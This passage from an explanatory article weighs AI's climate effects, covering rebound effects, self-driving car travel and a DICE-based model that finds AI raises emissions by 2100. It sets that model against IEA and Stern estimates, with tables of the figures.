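This leaves out the energy used to train the model the engineers relied on. Defenders of AI can fairly argue that perhaps nobody could afford to train a model for engineers alone, so the millions of people who pay for chatbots are funding a tool that also helps the climate. But most of the electricity goes into using models, not training them. Rottenberg and colleagues estimate that training GPT-4 took about 7,200 MWh and that ChatGPT queries in July 2025 used about 750 MWh a day, so ten days of queries would use more than the whole training run. Newer models probably take far more energy to train, but people also use them more and for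 heavier tasks.

Rolnick is therefore right about the main point, though whether AI does good or harm depends more on how a model is used than on what type it is. An engineer's work with a general model can justify the electricity used for that work and for a share of the model's training, but not the electricity used for videos that other customers generate on the same chips. Those videos may be worth having for other reasons, but they need to be justified separately.

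### Rebound

In *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (2025), Alexandra Sasha Luccioni, Emma Strubell and Kate Crawford argue that the debate about AI and the climate focuses too much on direct effects such as electricity and water use. They apply the *Jevons paradox*, named after the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient. They write that business incentives, government policy and social habits also affect whether more efficient AI reduces emissions.

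Data centres have followed a similar course. According to figures cited by Rottenberg and colleagues, their workload grew by 340% between 2015 and 2022, while their electricity use rose from 200 TWh to between 240 and 340 TWh. Electricity use per unit of work therefore fell by roughly two thirds. If the workload had not grown, data centres would have used about 55–75 TWh in 2022.

Not all of that growth is a rebound. People would have bought smartphones and watched more films online even if servers had not improved. Only the demand that appeared because computing became cheaper counts, and nobody has convincingly separated that demand from the rest of the growth. The figures do show that a large gain in efficiency does not guarantee lower electricity use.

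Self-driving cars offer a clearer example, because researchers have tried to measure how people would use them. Software can drive more smoothly than most people and choose better routes. If it cuts the energy used per kilometre by a share s, the saving disappears once the distance travelled grows by

s ÷ (1 − s)

For a 10% saving, an 11% increase in distance is enough.

In an experiment published in 2018, Mustapha Harb and colleagues gave 13 people in the San Francisco area a free chauffeur for a week, as a stand-in for a car that drives itself. The participants could sleep or work on the way, and could send the car on errands without them. The distance their cars travelled rose by 83%. With a 10% saving per kilometre, energy use would still rise by about 65%:

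0.9 × 1.83 ≈ 1.65

Thirteen people are too few for a reliable average, and a free chauffeur is a novelty that people will want to make the most of. Robotaxis, unlike the chauffeur, charge for every trip, which discourages extra ones. But some people might move further from work if they owned a self-driving car, an effect that one week with a chauffeur can't capture. A 2016 analysis of American road transport by Zia Wadud, Don MacKenzie and Paul Leiby found that automation could plausibly cut energy use by nearly half or almost double it.

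Extra kilometres are cleaner in an electric car, but that benefit comes from the battery rather than from AI, as it does with Waymo's taxis. AI's own contribution is the emissions saved by smoother driving minus those added by extra trips, and it could easily be negative.

### When AI makes the whole economy grow

A rebound can extend far beyond the product that became more efficient. If AI makes workers more productive, people have more money, and they spend some of it on flights, bigger houses and other things that cause emissions. The savings forecasts don't include these emissions.

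Huiying Ye, Richard Tol and Fangzhi Wang included it in August 2026, in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*. They adapted DICE, a well-known model in which economic output causes emissions, emissions cause warming, and warming in turn damages the economy. They added an AI sector with its own investment, which speeds up productivity growth and lets machines take over more work. In simplified form, the model calculates emissions before any climate policy as

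emissions = (1 − share saved by AI) × (ordinary capital × its carbon intensity + AI capital × its carbon intensity)

where *capital* means machines, buildings and equipment. AI capital has a higher carbon intensity because data centres use so much power.

Ye and colleagues ran the model for two futures. In one, AI affects growth about as much as earlier information technology did, and income per person grows by 2.1% a year in the second half of the century, rather than slowing to 1.8% by 2100 as it would without AI. In the other, AI is a new industrial revolution and growth reaches 4.1% in 2100. Climate policy is weak in both, with an average carbon price that starts at $6 a tonne in 2020 and rises by 2.5% a year, to about $43 in 2100.

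| Emissions in 2100 (billion tonnes of CO2) | AI like earlier information technology | AI like an industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 61.8 | 61.8 |
| Added by economic growth | 12.8 | 21.2 |
| Added by AI's own computing | 9.9 | 40.4 |
| Saved by AI applications | −8.3 | −12.3 |
| With AI | 76.2 | 111.1 |

AI adds 0.1°C of warming by 2100 in the modest case and 0.8°C in the extreme one, which brings total warming to 4.2°C. To cancel its own added emissions, AI would have to lower the carbon intensity of the whole economy by about 28% in the modest case and 90% in the extreme one. In the model, the reduction is only about 10% in either case. Based on the figures for 2100 alone, reductions of 27% and 50% would be enough, so the 90% threshold presumably reflects a stricter test than offsetting that year's emissions.

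The researchers assumed that AI applications would cut emissions by 3 billion tonnes in 2035, at no extra cost. This assumption is generous, given the weak evidence for such savings. The figure is about halfway between the IEA's estimate and that of Stern and colleagues.

Their assumptions about computing were much less favourable to AI. For the AI sector's starting emissions they used 220 million tonnes, which came from estimates for *all* data centres around 2020, when AI was a small part of what data centres did. De Vries-Gao puts the emissions from AI's electricity at 33–80 million tonnes even in 2025. The high starting point raises their estimates for the whole century. In the extreme case, AI's computing alone emits almost as much in 2100 as the whole world does now, which is hard to believe if solar power and batteries keep getting cheaper. The model has no separate energy sector,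 so data centre owners in it can't choose a cleaner power plant.

If AI's computing produced only a third of the emissions and everything else stayed the same, the modest case's increase in emissions in 2100 would fall from about 14 billion tonnes to 8 billion. AI would still add to emissions even if its computing caused none, because economic growth would add 12.8 billion tonnes and a 10% saving would remove only about 7.5 billion. Under weak climate policy, the conclusion that AI adds to emissions therefore depends more on economic growth than on data centres.

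The model also assumes weak climate policy, which is a strong assumption. In its baseline, global emissions are about 50% higher in 2100 than they are today. The UN Environment Programme's 2025 assessment put warming under current policies at about 2.8°C, well below the roughly 3.4°C the model reaches without AI.

It is also debatable whether emissions from growth are a fair criticism of AI. The same criticism would apply to better schools or a cure for malaria, since healthier and better educated people also earn and spend more. Growth belongs in an estimate of AI's effect on emissions, but higher incomes are a benefit, and few people would give them up to avoid emissions that cleaner energy could prevent.

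### Why the economy-wide estimates disagree

The IEA reached a much smaller estimate in 2026. Working with the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, it estimated task by task how much AI could raise productivity, and how the extra growth would affect energy use. It found that world energy demand in 2035 would be 1–4% higher than without that growth. The effect is small because most of the growth would come from services such as finance and software in rich countries, where an extra dollar of output takes relatively little energy.

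The IEA estimates that AI could save 3% in the same year. This figure and the 1–4% may have different denominators, so subtracting one from the other, which gives a change in energy demand of −2% to +1%, may be wrong. The 3% is a share of final consumption, the roughly 450 exajoules that homes and businesses use, so the possible saving is 13.5 exajoules. Total energy supply, which includes the heat lost in power plants, is around 650 exajoules. Growth adds 4.5–18 exajoules if the 1–4% refers to final consumption, or 6.5–26 exajoules if it refers to total supply. The possible saving lies inside both ranges.

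The two estimates also differ in how likely they are to come true. Energy companies would have to overcome shortages of skills, data and equipment to achieve the savings. The growth could come from banks and software firms that face fewer of these obstacles. If AI spreads quickly through offices and slowly through factories and power grids, the extra demand will arrive before the savings.

The table compares these results with the forecast by Stern and colleagues.

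| Estimate | Year | Growth caused by AI | Savings | Set against them | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern and colleagues | 2035 | Left out | 3.2–5.4 billion tonnes | 0.4–1.6 billion tonnes from data centres and AI | Large reduction |
| IEA (2026) | 2035 | Modest, mostly in services | 3% of final energy use, if companies adopt AI widely | 1–4% more energy demand | Close to zero, could be either |
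| Ye and colleagues, modest case | 2100 | 2.1% a year instead of 1.8% | 8.3 billion tonnes | 22.7 billion tonnes from growth and computing | 14.4 billion tonnes added |
| Ye and colleagues, extreme case | 2100 | 4.1% a year instead of 1.8% | 12.3 billion tonnes | 61.6 billion tonnes from growth and computing | 49.3 billion tonnes added |

The biggest difference is whether the estimate includes growth at all. Adding the IEA's 1–4% to the forecast by Stern and colleagues would reduce their net saving but not necessarily cancel it. The world's energy use emits about 38 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, so 1–4% of that is 0.4–1.5 billion tonnes. The amount is probably lower if the growth is mostly in countries with cleaner power.

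The time horizon matters almost as much. Growth compounds, but savings run into limits, because once software has tuned a chiller, further tuning saves little. An extra half a percentage point of growth a year makes an economy about 5% larger after ten years and 45% larger after 75. AI could therefore reduce emissions slightly in 2035 and increase them substantially by 2100. In the extreme case of the DICE-based model, emissions from the rest of the economy fall at first, because investors move money from ordinary businesses into AI.

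The estimates also measure different things. A percentage of energy demand is a poor guide to warming unless we know where the energy comes from. Extra demand adds hardly any CO2 if wind and nuclear plants supply it, and saving energy on a grid that is already clean avoids hardly any.

The two groups of modellers agree on this last point. The IEA finds that energy policy and energy technology affect demand far more than an AI boom could. Ye and colleagues find that under weak policy, the damage from AI's extra warming cancels a fifth of its economic gains in the modest case and a quarter in the extreme one. If governments hold warming to 2°C, AI's extra emissions have to be offset by deeper cuts elsewhere. Those cuts and the remaining climate damage together cost about 11% of the gains in the modest case and 3% in the extreme one. Investment in AI is also higher in their model with the 2°C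 limit than without it, because an economy with less climate damage makes better use of the machines.
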